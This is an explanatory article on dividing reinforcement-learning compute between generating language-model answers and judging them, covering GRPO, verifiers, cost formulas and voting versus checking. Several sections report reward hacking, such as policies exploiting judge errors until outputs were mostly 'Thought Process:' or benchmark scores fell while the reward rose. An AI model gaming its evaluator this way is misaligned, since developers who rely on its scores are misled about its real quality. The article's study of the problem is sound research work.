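# Dividing compute between generating answers and judging them in reinforcement learning

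## How a language model is trained on judged answers

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving each of its attempts a numerical score, then changing the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use it after an earlier phase in which the model becomes fluent by learning to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning then makes the model better at particular tasks, such as solving equations or writing programs that run.

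The policy is the model being trained. It responds to a prompt with an answer, also called a rollout. The evaluator turns the answer into a number, and one run of the evaluator on one answer is called a verdict. The evaluator may be a few lines of code or a language model larger than the policy. This choice matters because a language model that judges answers needs the same expensive chips as the one that writes them.

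### One training step

Most open reasoning models owe their training to some version of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and made famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A step begins with a prompt, say a mathematics problem. The policy writes G answers to it, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ. The evaluator gives each a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then compares each reward with those of the whole group:

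A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, std is the standard deviation (the spread of the rewards), and A_i is the advantage of answer i. Take four answers of which one is correct, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. (The exact figures depend on how one computes the spread, a point that *OR Else* (2026) raises; dividing by G − 1 instead of G gives 1.5 and −0.5.)

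The algorithm then updates the policy's weights so that the tokens of the correct answer become more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, each in proportion to its advantage. To keep the change small, it limits how far one batch can shift the probability of an answer and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The updated policy generates the answers for the next step.

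PPO, the older algorithm on which GRPO is based, needs a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how well an answer should score. GRPO saves the cost of that model by using the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt, so it needs many answers per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. The first model in *DeepSeek-R1* generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, all of which had to be judged.

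The policy learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. This happens when a problem is far too hard or far too easy for the policy. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the spread also gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers earn the same reward. One correct answer among sixteen has an advantage of 3.87, more than twice that of one among four. Some researchers drop the division for this reason, but the policy then learns less from rare successes on hard questions.

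### From exact programs to reasoning judges

The evaluator that needs the least compute is a program. It compares a final answer with an answer key, runs submitted code against a set of tests, or checks every step of a formal proof. This takes almost no compute because somebody has already written the key, the tests or the formal statement. Some answers need rewriting before a program can check them. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 129 pages and took months to verify by hand. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the language model Claude took 11 days to write a version that the proof checker Lean can verify, which is 13 million lines long.

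Programs can also reject correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers for mathematical answers. An answer that passed was almost certainly correct, but the checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers because no set of rules covers every way of writing the same thing. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training with a rule-based checker to training with a model as checker. It found little difference when the answers were mostly numbers, but a large one when they were complex mathematical expressions. A rule-based program cannot judge an essay or a piece of medical advice.

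The discriminative verifier is next in order of compute. It is a language model retrained to output a score instead of text, and it reads the problem and the answer in a single pass and returns a number between 0 and 1. A generative verifier can still write text. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) asked such a model "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, which still takes only a single short output. They then had the model write a step-by-step check of the answer before the Yes or No.

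One example from the paper shows how the extra writing can help a verifier catch a mistake. A man cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix at $10 a month plus two other services that cost $10 each, with 20% off the pair. He saves $34. The answer being judged missed the word "each", priced the pair at $8 instead of $16, and concluded that he saves $42. The discriminative verifier scored this answer 0.999. The generative verifier worked through the steps, recomputed the price of the pair, found the mistake and gave the answer a score of 0.0015.

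A reasoning judge writes a long chain of reasoning before its verdict. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the judge could write up to 4,096 tokens about an answer of at most 2,048. If an evaluator's writing is partly random, the trainer can also run it several times on the same answer and average the results. This helps because a written check may contain mistakes, and mistakes that differ from run to run tend to cancel out. The score of 0.0015 was an average over 32 separate checks.

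### Wrong verdicts and reward hacking

An evaluator can make two kinds of error. A false negative is the rejection of a correct answer, as when a teacher marking homework gives no mark for "180 minutes" because the answer key has "3 hours". A false positive is the acceptance of a wrong answer, as when the teacher ticks a page of confident working that arrives at the wrong result. If the pupils notice that full pages earn ticks, they will write fuller pages and worse mathematics, and their marks will still go up. This is reward hacking, in which the reward rises because the answers exploit the evaluator's errors, while real quality stalls or falls.

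In the group of four answers above, a single wrong verdict does the following to the advantages.

| Answer | All verdicts right | One wrong answer accepted | The correct answer rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | +1.73 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 (wrong) | −0.58 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.58 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 (wrong) | −0.58 | −1 | 0 |

The false negative removes the training signal. The false positive makes the update promote answer 2, which is wrong, just as strongly as answer 1.

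Different evaluators tend to make different mistakes. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On one set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, whereas a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. There are exceptions, such as a reward model for mathematics that accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones. Unit tests tend to err by accepting faulty programs, since a program passes whenever no test triggers its fault.

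Reward hacking happens in practice. When DeepSeek trained a policy against a model that scored helpfulness, the reward kept climbing while the policy's results on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, got worse. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this susceptibility as a reason for using only rule-based rewards on mathematics, code and logic. DeepSeek had to use model-based rewards for general prompts, but limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes a more extreme case, in which the judge overrated phrases that typically open a piece of reasoning, and by the end 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". A judging error that the policy can learn to trigger does far more damage than a random one.

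### Is checking easier than producing?

Training a language model on judged answers requires a way to tell good answers from bad, preferably one that takes less compute than generating them. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) argues that many tasks are easier to check than to solve. A sudoku takes a long time to solve because one has to try many candidates against the constraints, but anyone can check a filled grid by looking along its rows, columns and boxes. Wei adds that people can make other tasks easier to check by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance. From this he derives a "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

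Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has so far solved most benchmarks, and most benchmarks are easy to verify. But a benchmark that was hard to verify would be unlikely to become popular, as Wei also notes, so this evidence includes few cases that could contradict the law. Wei also acknowledges that checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

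The alignment researcher John Wentworth raises a more basic objection in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). Wentworth argues that the intuition that checking is easier comes from thinking about problems in NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The intuition therefore doesn't show that checking is easier for problems in general. Wentworth's counterexample is halting. Anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Security is similar, because a programmer can keep to constructions that are plainly safe, while a verifier must take whatever code arrives and rule out a flaw anywhere in it.

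In the comments on Wentworth's post, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted the point about arbitrary software but disputed its importance. He argued that if it isn't obvious that a program halts, one can ask for a simpler program. He also argued that although it is hard to tell whether code has a hole, it is usually easy to confirm a hole that has been pointed out, so a second model can help by looking for them. Another commenter replied that finding holes one at a time never shows that none are left.

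In training, the direct counterpart of Christiano's first remedy is an evaluator that rejects whatever it cannot follow, but this evaluator will also reject correct answers that are hard to read. Wentworth's concern also applies with some force, because he expects checking to fail mainly where something is searching for the verifier's blind spots, and a training run is such a search. Each update makes the kinds of answers the evaluator accepts more likely, so once the policy happens on a kind of wrong answer that passes, it will produce more of that kind.

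Wentworth's software example has become weaker since 2022, at least in part. Proving by hand that the seL4 operating-system kernel is correct took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). For a program of 18,000 machine instructions, the proof is about 600,000 lines long, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program can check such a proof, but the proof covers only what the specification states, in this case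 that the software does not crash on any input up to 64 megabytes. The objection still applies to qualities that nobody has written down formally, including most of what people want from an essay or from advice.

### Choosing an answer and training on it

An evaluator can serve two purposes. One is best-of-N selection, in which a finished model writes N answers to a question, the evaluator ranks them, and the user receives the top one. Zhang and colleagues used their generative verifier this way and raised the share of grade-school mathematics problems that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro solved from 73% to 93.4%, without changing the model. A wrong verdict causes at most one bad choice and does not affect the next question.

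When an evaluator's verdicts serve as training rewards, they change the model that writes the next answers, so the evaluator's errors affect the text it later has to judge. Huang and colleagues used a small model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, then fine-tuned it for this task. On a fixed set of answers, fine-tuning raised the share of wrongly rejected answers that the model accepted from 49% to 62%, and the model also accepted fewer wrong answers. But when the models were used in training, the policy averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks with the untuned model and only 55.6 with the tuned one, barely above the 55.0 it reached with the rule-based checker alone. The policy had learned to exploit the tuned model's errors, which is known as reward hacking. The gap is small and comes from a single 7-billion-parameter policy, but Liu and colleagues found the same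 mismatch with judges of general helpfulness. Static accuracy, meaning how often an evaluator is right on a fixed set of answers, is therefore an unreliable guide to how useful the evaluator will be as a source of reward.

Training compute must be divided between generating answers and judging them. Judging no longer takes a negligible share. Liu and colleagues note that reasoning judges "can take at least as much compute as the policies" they help to train. On a problem that the policy solves one time in ten, going from 8 answers to 16 raises the chance of getting at least one correct answer from 57% to 81%. But the policy learns nothing from a correct answer unless the evaluator accepts it, and each additional wrong answer is another chance for a false positive, so extra compute might be better used to improve the judging.

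## What a reward costs compared with an answer

Whether extra compute should go to generating answers or judging them depends first on how much compute each takes. Engineers usually estimate this in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, because a rule of thumb gives the total from a model's size and the number of tokens it processes.

### Counting operations

For each token it reads or writes, a language model does about 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition, per parameter (a number it learned in training). *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) uses this as the standard estimate. Training on a token takes about 6 operations per parameter, 2 to run the model over the text and 4 to work backward and find how each parameter should change.

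Let N be the number of parameters in the policy and L the number of tokens in its answer. Let M be the number of parameters in the judge and V the number of tokens in its verdict. The policy writes the answer and then trains on it, while the judge reads the answer and writes a verdict, so the cost per answer and the cost per verdict are:

c_g = 2NL + 6NL = 8NL

c_v = 2M(L + V)

A judge the same size as the policy that only reads the answer and outputs a score therefore uses a quarter as much compute as the answer. If it also writes as many tokens as it reads, it uses half as much compute as the answer.

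Suppose a policy with 32 billion parameters (32B) writes an answer of 4,000 tokens. Writing it takes 2 × 32 billion × 4,000 = 256 trillion operations and learning from it takes 768 trillion, or 1,024 trillion in all. An 8B judge that reads the answer and writes 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 8 billion × 5,000 = 80 trillion, about 7% of the total for writing, learning and judging. A 32B judge that reads the answer and writes 4,000 tokens takes 512 trillion, which would be a third of the total.

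A judge can give several verdicts on an answer while reading it only once. As a model reads, it computes intermediate results for every token, and the software that runs it can keep these in memory. The compute for eight verdicts is then 2M(L + 8V) instead of 16M(L + V), because only the writing is repeated.

| Judging of one 4,000-token answer | Trillion operations | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
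| 8B judge, score only | 64 | 6% |
| 8B judge, one verdict of 1,000 tokens | 80 | 7% |
| 8B judge, eight verdicts with reuse | 192 | 16% |
| 8B judge, eight verdicts without reuse | 640 | 38% |
| 32B judge, one verdict of 4,000 tokens | 512 | 33% |
| 32B judge, eight verdicts with reuse | 2,304 | 69% |
| 32B judge, eight verdicts without reuse | 4,096 | 80% |

Reuse cuts the compute for the eight short verdicts by 70%, but for the eight long ones by only 44%, because most of the compute for long verdicts goes into writing them. The shared text has to come first in the prompt, since the stored results for a token depend on everything before it. The judge in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) checks answers against lists of criteria, and its prompt puts the conversation first, as a stored prefix, followed by the criteria. The prompt covers three criteria per call and specifies verdicts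 without explanations, which keeps the output short.

The formulas leave out the prompt and the grading instructions, which the judge also has to read, and the extra work of relating distant tokens to each other in very long texts. Some recipes also run a frozen reference copy of the policy over every answer, which adds 2NL. In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token passes through only part of the network, N and M count only the active parameters. For example, a model labelled 235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token.

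The judge may also read less than the policy writes. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, the judge reads only the final answer, not the reasoning. If 3,500 of the 4,000 tokens in the example were reasoning, the 8B judge would read 500 tokens, and its share would fall from 7% to about 2%.

### Search, learning and reward

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, apply this kind of account to actual training runs. They group the operations into search (writing answers), learning (updating the policy) and reward (running the evaluator), and ask how best to divide a fixed amount of compute among them.

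Wilhelm and Kao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 policies with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with two answers per problem and at most 2,048 tokens per answer. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices determines the number of trainable parameters. At each of three compute budgets, they tried a range of ranks and gave the lower ranks more training steps to keep total compute roughly equal. For the 3B policy, they ran this grid with four reward systems, for a total of 108 runs. Three of the systems were rule-based, and the fourth was an imitation of step-by-step scoring that takes little compute. Another 27 runs used a real process reward model, a 7B evaluator that scores each step of a solution.

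The best observed share of compute for learning was about 0.72 under the rule-based rewards and 0.44 under the process reward model. Wilhelm and Kao attribute the lower share to the compute the evaluator uses, and they reject reading it as advice to train less when the evaluator is a model. Their compute formulas support this explanation. They count a LoRA update as about 85% of a full one, so at the usual 2 operations per parameter for generation and 6 for training, each token takes 2N operations to generate and about 5.1N to learn from. Learning's share is then 5.1 / 7.1 = 0.72. A 7B evaluator that reads the tokens of a 3B policy adds about 4.7N, and the share falls to 5.1 / 11.8 = 0.43.

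As long as the policy trains once on each token it writes, nearly every run will show these shares, whether its results are good or bad, because the number of steps cancels out and the rank hardly matters. A 7B evaluator used with a 3B policy takes about 39% of the compute budget. The two figures reflect that pairing and are little help in deciding how best to divide the budget.

The runs also show little benefit from the compute used on the process reward model. The best policy trained with it solved 71.4% of 500 test problems, against 70.8% for the best one trained on a plain check of the final answer, a difference of three problems. In the runs that varied the policy's size, Wilhelm and Kao tried to predict a run's reward from its learning share, but always guessing the average gave a smaller error than any formula that used the share. They note that they tested one model family with LoRA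 and few random seeds, and they claim no general law. The work remains useful for its recommendation that researchers report the three amounts separately.

### When the judge compares answers

Some judges compare two answers instead of scoring one. Comparing every pair in a group of G answers takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a group of four needs six comparisons instead of four scores. A group of 16 needs 120 comparisons instead of 16 scores. Judges can also favor an answer because of its position. *MatrixReward* (2026) notes that judging each pair in both orders to guard against this doubles the number of requests.

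Liu and colleagues found that, with eight answers per prompt, training took roughly six times as long with a judge that compared answers in pairs as with one that scored them singly, on the same hardware. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so the pairwise judge needs 3.5 times as many calls, and it reads two answers in each. The researchers gave the extra compute as their reason for not running larger experiments with pairwise judges.

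Developers have several ways to avoid comparing every pair of answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* arranges the 16 answers in a circle and compares each with the next, which takes 16 comparisons and puts every answer once in each position. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes a scheme that picks one answer at random as a pivot and compares the others with it in both orders. This takes 2(G − 1) comparisons for a group of G answers, or 30 for a group of 16. *IRPM* (2026) lists as an earlier remedy a knockout tournament, in which the number of comparisons grows roughly as G log G.

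The table applies these counts to the worked example, in which the 32B policy generates 16 answers of 4,000 tokens each. An 8B judge writes 1,000 tokens per call and reuses nothing.

| Scheme | Judge calls | Judge's share of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Score each answer alone | 16 | 7% |
| Circle | 16 | 12% |
| Pivot, both orders | 30 | 21% |
| All pairs, one order | 120 | 51% |
| All pairs, both orders | 240 | 68% |

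Schemes that use fewer comparisons lose some information. In a circle, an answer's reward depends on which two neighbors it is compared with. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reduces this effect by having the judge give each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 as well as a ranking. The reward is the average of an answer's scores from its two comparisons. With a pivot, every other answer is compared with the same opponent, but if the pivot is excellent and the judge reports only wins and losses, all the others lose and earn the same reward.

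A fixed reference answer has a similar weakness. According to *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), the online retailer Shopee trained a policy on the scale of a hundred billion parameters using an 8B judge. Where a reference answer is available, the judge compares each of the policy's answers with it, and the reward is 1 if the policy's answer is at least as good and 0 if it is worse. This needs only one comparison per answer, but once the policy reliably matches the reference, every answer in the group gets 1 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

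### Operations, time and money

A count of operations is not enough to work out how long a computation takes or how much it costs. In *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, a review of research on allocating compute, Emadi (2026) stresses that operations, tokens, money, energy and delay "are not interchangeable", because converting one into another requires assumptions about hardware, batching, utilization and prices.

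Much of the difference arises because a model can read thousands of tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again, so it writes efficiently only when it works on many texts at the same time. The same number of operations usually takes longer in writing than in reading or training.

Both the operations and the seconds are known for the work of Labiad and colleagues. Their policy is a 7B model that writes lists of hints for hard mathematics problems, and a list's reward depends on how often a frozen 32B model solves the problem with those hints. For each problem, the policy writes eight lists and the frozen model writes 128 answers for each list. Each problem therefore takes 1,024 answers and 1,024 judge calls before the policy can learn from it.

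A typical training step lasted about 413 seconds. Generating the frozen model's answers took about 300 seconds and judging took about 85, so evaluating the hints took 93% of the time. Writing the hints took only 18 seconds and updating the policy about 10. The 32B model also served as the judge, because a separate judge of that quality would have needed its own GPUs.

Based on the average lengths that Labiad and colleagues report, the frozen model's answers to one list of hints take about 6,800 trillion operations, and the policy's writing and learning take about 53 trillion. The ratio is nearly 130 to 1 in operations but about 11 to 1 in time (300 seconds to 28). A plausible reason is that the many short answers kept the chips far busier than the few lists of hints did. A hardware plan based on the operation count alone would have been wrong by a factor of more than ten.

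GPUs also come in whole units. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), each run used two GPUs for the policy and one for the judge. The judge writes only one token per criterion, Yes or No, but it takes up a third of the hardware because its weights must be stored in GPU memory.

Liu and colleagues divided their hardware equally between training and judging. Four machines with eight A100 GPUs each trained the policy, and another four ran the reasoning judge. The 1,200 training steps took about 120 hours, or 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for judging. Their most thorough 8B judge wrote 982 tokens of reasoning on average. For an 8B policy and a 1,000-token answer, the formulas suggest that judging takes a smaller share of the operations, about a third. The GPU-hours include all the time the machines were reserved, even if they were idle. If the trainer has to wait for verdicts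 and the judge has to wait for answers, each group of machines is idle for part of every step.

Training the judge also takes compute. Liu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges to imitate a stronger model, which took two or three passes over the data at about 10 hours each on eight GPUs. They then trained the judges by reinforcement learning for 100 to 200 steps, at about 20 hours per 100 steps on 32 GPUs. The two stages together took between 800 and 1,500 GPU-hours, or 10% to 20% of the compute for one policy run, not counting the stronger model's annotation of about 164,000 examples. Each judge is trained only once, so this compute matters less to a developer who trains many policies against the same judge.

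Emadi lists omitted costs among the three most common faults in comparisons of this kind. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* discloses such an omission, stating that its reported 1,415 hours on machines with eight H100 GPUs each cover only policy training. Some of its judges ran locally, and others ran behind a paid API that bills by token rather than by GPU-hour. Providers commonly charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads, and less for text it has already processed. A long verdict can therefore cost more money than its share of operations suggests, and rereading the same text can cost less.

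### Judges in large training runs

NVIDIA's setup guide *Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists how many four-GPU machines the company assigns to each part of training. One group of machines updates the policy, a second generates answers, and a third runs the training environments. Judges take up most of the third group. When the two main judges run on separate machines, they use 20, and only four remain in the third group.

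| Training stage | Updating | Writing answers | Judges and environments | Last group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main stage, many kinds of task | 64 | 172 | 20 | 8% |
| Reasoning | 64 | 54 | 10 | 8% |
| Chat | 32 | 28 | 20 | 25% |
| Instruction following | 32 | 28 | 20 | 25% |
| Software engineering | 64 | 64 | 0 | 0% |

The share of machines used for judging depends on the kind of evaluator. In software engineering, tests determine the reward, so no judge is needed. In the chat stage, the only reward comes from a model that compares answers in pairs, and judging takes a quarter of the machines, almost as many as the policy needs to write its answers. The main stage uses both programs and judges, so its 8% is an average over tasks that need almost no compute to judge and tasks that need a great deal.

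These figures also show that machine time can be far from proportional to the number of operations. By the formulas, learning from an answer takes three times as many operations as writing it, yet in the main stage NVIDIA assigns 2.7 times as many machines to writing as to learning. If both groups are equally busy, an operation takes about eight times as much machine time in writing as in learning. In the other stages, the factor is 2.5 to 3. A judge that writes at length would also need this extra machine time per operation. With these factors, and with reading as efficient as training, the 32B judge that writes 4,000 tokens would take roughly 40% to 45% of the machine time instead of a third.

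The same effect helps a judge that only reads. The last stage of the Ultra model's training uses specialized versions of the model as teachers. A teacher reads the policy's answer without generating any text, and the trainer rewards each token according to how much more probable it is under the teacher than under the policy. A teacher of the policy's size should take 20% of the operations, but the teachers occupy only 20 of 224 machines, or 9%. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the model's technical report, adds that sampling more than one answer per prompt brought no further benefit in this stage. Because every token gets a reward, the policy can learn from a single answer without a group to compare it with.

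NVIDIA has used large models as judges. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, a small model that it compares with models of 20 to 30 billion parameters, it built the judge from Qwen3-235B-A22B. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports building the judge from the same Qwen3 model but using it throughout the main stage as well as in a final chat stage, so judging took compute throughout the run. For Ultra, NVIDIA built the judge from the same 550B-A55B model as the policy, because larger policies tended to exploit weaknesses in smaller reward models.

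Keeping such a large judge busy matters as much as the number of operations it performs, because each copy of the Ultra judge occupies four GPUs even when it has no answers to read. Under the setup guide, several training jobs can share one set of judges, so one job can use them while another updates its policy. For *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA also put answer generation and policy updates on separate GPUs, so the policy keeps generating answers while the trainer computes an update. The judges then get a steadier supply of answers, although some come from a slightly older version of the policy.

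## Splitting a fixed budget when choosing among finished answers

The trade-off between generating answers and judging them is simplest when the model is no longer being trained. Given a question and a fixed amount of compute, the model can use all of the compute to generate answers and submit the most common one, or it can generate fewer answers and use the rest to check them.

### Voting or checking

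Submitting the most common answer is called majority voting, or self-consistency. If a model attempts a problem 100 times and gets 42 in 35 attempts, while the other 65 answers scatter over many values, majority voting selects 42. Voting needs no evaluator, but it fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one. It also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it does not work for essays.

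Checking can rescue a correct answer that is in the minority. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked which method solves more problems for the same compute. In their setup one model both writes the answers and checks them. An answer's score is the average over its K written verdicts, and the answer with the highest score wins. If a verdict is λ times as long as an answer, the compute for one question, in units of one answer, is:

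C = G(1 + λK)

Voting uses no verdicts, so its compute is G. The formula counts only the tokens the model writes, not those it reads, so it somewhat understates the compute for checking.

In the main experiments, answers were limited to 1,024 tokens and verdicts to 2,048, so λ was 2. Suppose the budget is 520 units and the model solves the problem one time in ten.

| Verdicts per answer | Units per answer | Answers | Chance that at least one is correct |
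|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (voting) | 1 | 520 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 3 | 173 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 9 | 57 | 99.8% |
| 8 | 17 | 30 | 96% |
| 16 | 33 | 15 | 79% |
| 32 | 65 | 8 | 57% |

With 32 verdicts per answer, the model fails 43% of the time even with a perfect verifier, because it has generated no correct answer to choose. With voting, the correct answer almost certainly appears, typically about 52 times, but it loses if any single wrong answer appears more often.

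Earlier comparisons held the number of answers equal, which makes checking look efficient because it leaves out the compute spent on verdicts. Singhi and colleagues found that with 32 verdicts per answer, checking matched voting with a quarter as many answers. But each checked answer takes 65 times as much compute as an unchecked one, so checking used about 16 times as much compute overall. When they also varied the number of verdicts, checking still needed 8 times the compute of voting to match it. The pattern held for other models and harder problems, though the multiples varied widely.

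| Model and problems | Compute to match voting | Largest gain reported | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | almost double | 256× |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

MATH is a set of high-school competition problems, and AIME is a harder contest. Checking answers works better than voting at large budgets because voting stops improving at around 128 answers, after which more answers leave the majority unchanged. The gains from checking were largest on hard problems, up to 30% in relative terms on the top difficulty level of MATH. They are small in absolute terms. The MATH results come from 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8% is at most five problems.

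These multiples depend heavily on the quality of the verdicts. Singhi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the 8B model for checking, and it reached the same success rate as the untuned version with up to 16 times less compute. It still usually needed at least 32 verdicts per answer to do well, which suggests that single verdicts were noisy.

### How the split changes with the budget

For budgets large enough to make checking worthwhile, Singhi and colleagues looked for the best combination of answers and verdicts at each budget and fitted curves to the results. For the 8B model, the best number of answers grew as C^0.57 and the best number of verdicts per answer as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. A budget ten times larger should therefore be spent on about 3.7 times as many answers and 2.5 times as many verdicts per answer. For example, 8 answers with 4 verdicts each would become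 about 30 answers with 10 verdicts each.

This is the basis for the advice that the number of answers should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of verdicts per answer. The figure is a ratio of exponents, which was 1.5 for the 8B model, 1.6 for the 70B model and 2.3 for the Qwen model. It doesn't mean that most of the compute should go to answers. In the plan with 30 answers and 10 verdicts each, checking takes 20 of every 21 units of compute.

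*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) tested whether such rules hold up in other settings. Its own method starts with a small labelled trial, typically 32 answers to each of a set of questions. It uses the trial to estimate how hard the questions are and how often the verifier errs, then picks the plan with the highest predicted success on new questions. The table shows how many percentage points each method fell short of the best plan in hindsight. The verifier was a panel of eight language-model judges, one of which was chosen at random for each call, and each call counted as one answer toward the budget. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

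| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Plan from a labelled trial | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Exponents of Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always one verdict per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine verdicts per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |

The exponents worked well on one benchmark and less well on the other. Iyengar had to adapt them to a different kind of verifier, so the test measures how well the rule transfers and does not refute the original finding.

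The judges err differently on the two benchmarks. On MATH-500 they shared their mistakes, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine calls instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the success rate hardly changed. On GPQA the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single call did, and the success rate rose by 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from.

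With very few answers, a verifier can lower the success rate. Iyengar studied a coding agent that resolved 32.5% of the issues in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues, with one attempt each. When a verifier discarded every attempt it rated below 0.5, the figure fell to 25.1%, because some of the discarded attempts were correct and there was nothing to replace them.

### Verdicts that take little compute

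Singhi and colleagues studied verifiers that write twice as much as the answer they check. A discriminative verifier takes far less compute because it scores an answer without writing anything. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained one with 1.5 billion parameters to score the answers of a 32B reasoning model. To reduce compute further, they removed the model's reasoning so the verifier read only the final write-up. Scoring 32 answers took 2% as much compute as writing them. One round of checks by Heimdall, a 32B generative verifier, took over 50% more compute than writing the answers, or about 76 times as much as the discriminative verifier.

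| Choosing among 32 answers | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no choice | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Vote weighted by score | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Average score, with a penalty for rare answers | 69.1% | 65.6% |

On AIME, picking the answer with the highest score did worse than a plain vote. As the number of answers grows, it becomes more likely that a wrong one gets an unusually high score and is picked. A weighted vote instead adds up the scores of all answers that agree, so six matching answers scored 0.6 each total 3.6 and beat a single wrong answer scored 0.95.

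The combination of votes and scores beat Heimdall at every budget below 2.2 × 10^16 operations, roughly the compute for 35 answers. Above that, extra answers helped little and Heimdall's written checks did better, in line with what Singhi and colleagues had found. The improvement over plain voting is less certain, because the 2.5-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to less than one of its 30 problems, though GPQA shows a gain of similar size.

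A small scorer can also learn to reproduce the judgments of much larger models. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, which combines 33 reward models and judges. Averaging verifiers works badly because their accuracy varies widely. An average of ten highly ranked reward models picked the right answer 69.1% of the time, compared with 72.2% for majority voting. The better verifiers should get more weight, but identifying them normally takes many labelled answers.

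Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree, using very few labels. If their errors are independent, two verifiers agree beyond chance only because both verdicts depend on whether the answer is correct. How often they agree then depends on their two accuracies and on the overall share of correct answers, which Weaver estimates from labels on 1% of the questions. Its 33 verifiers form 528 pairs, which give more than enough equations to solve for their error rates. Weaver picked a correct answer 87.7% of the time when choosing among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B on four benchmarks, compared with 91.9% for a perfect verifier.

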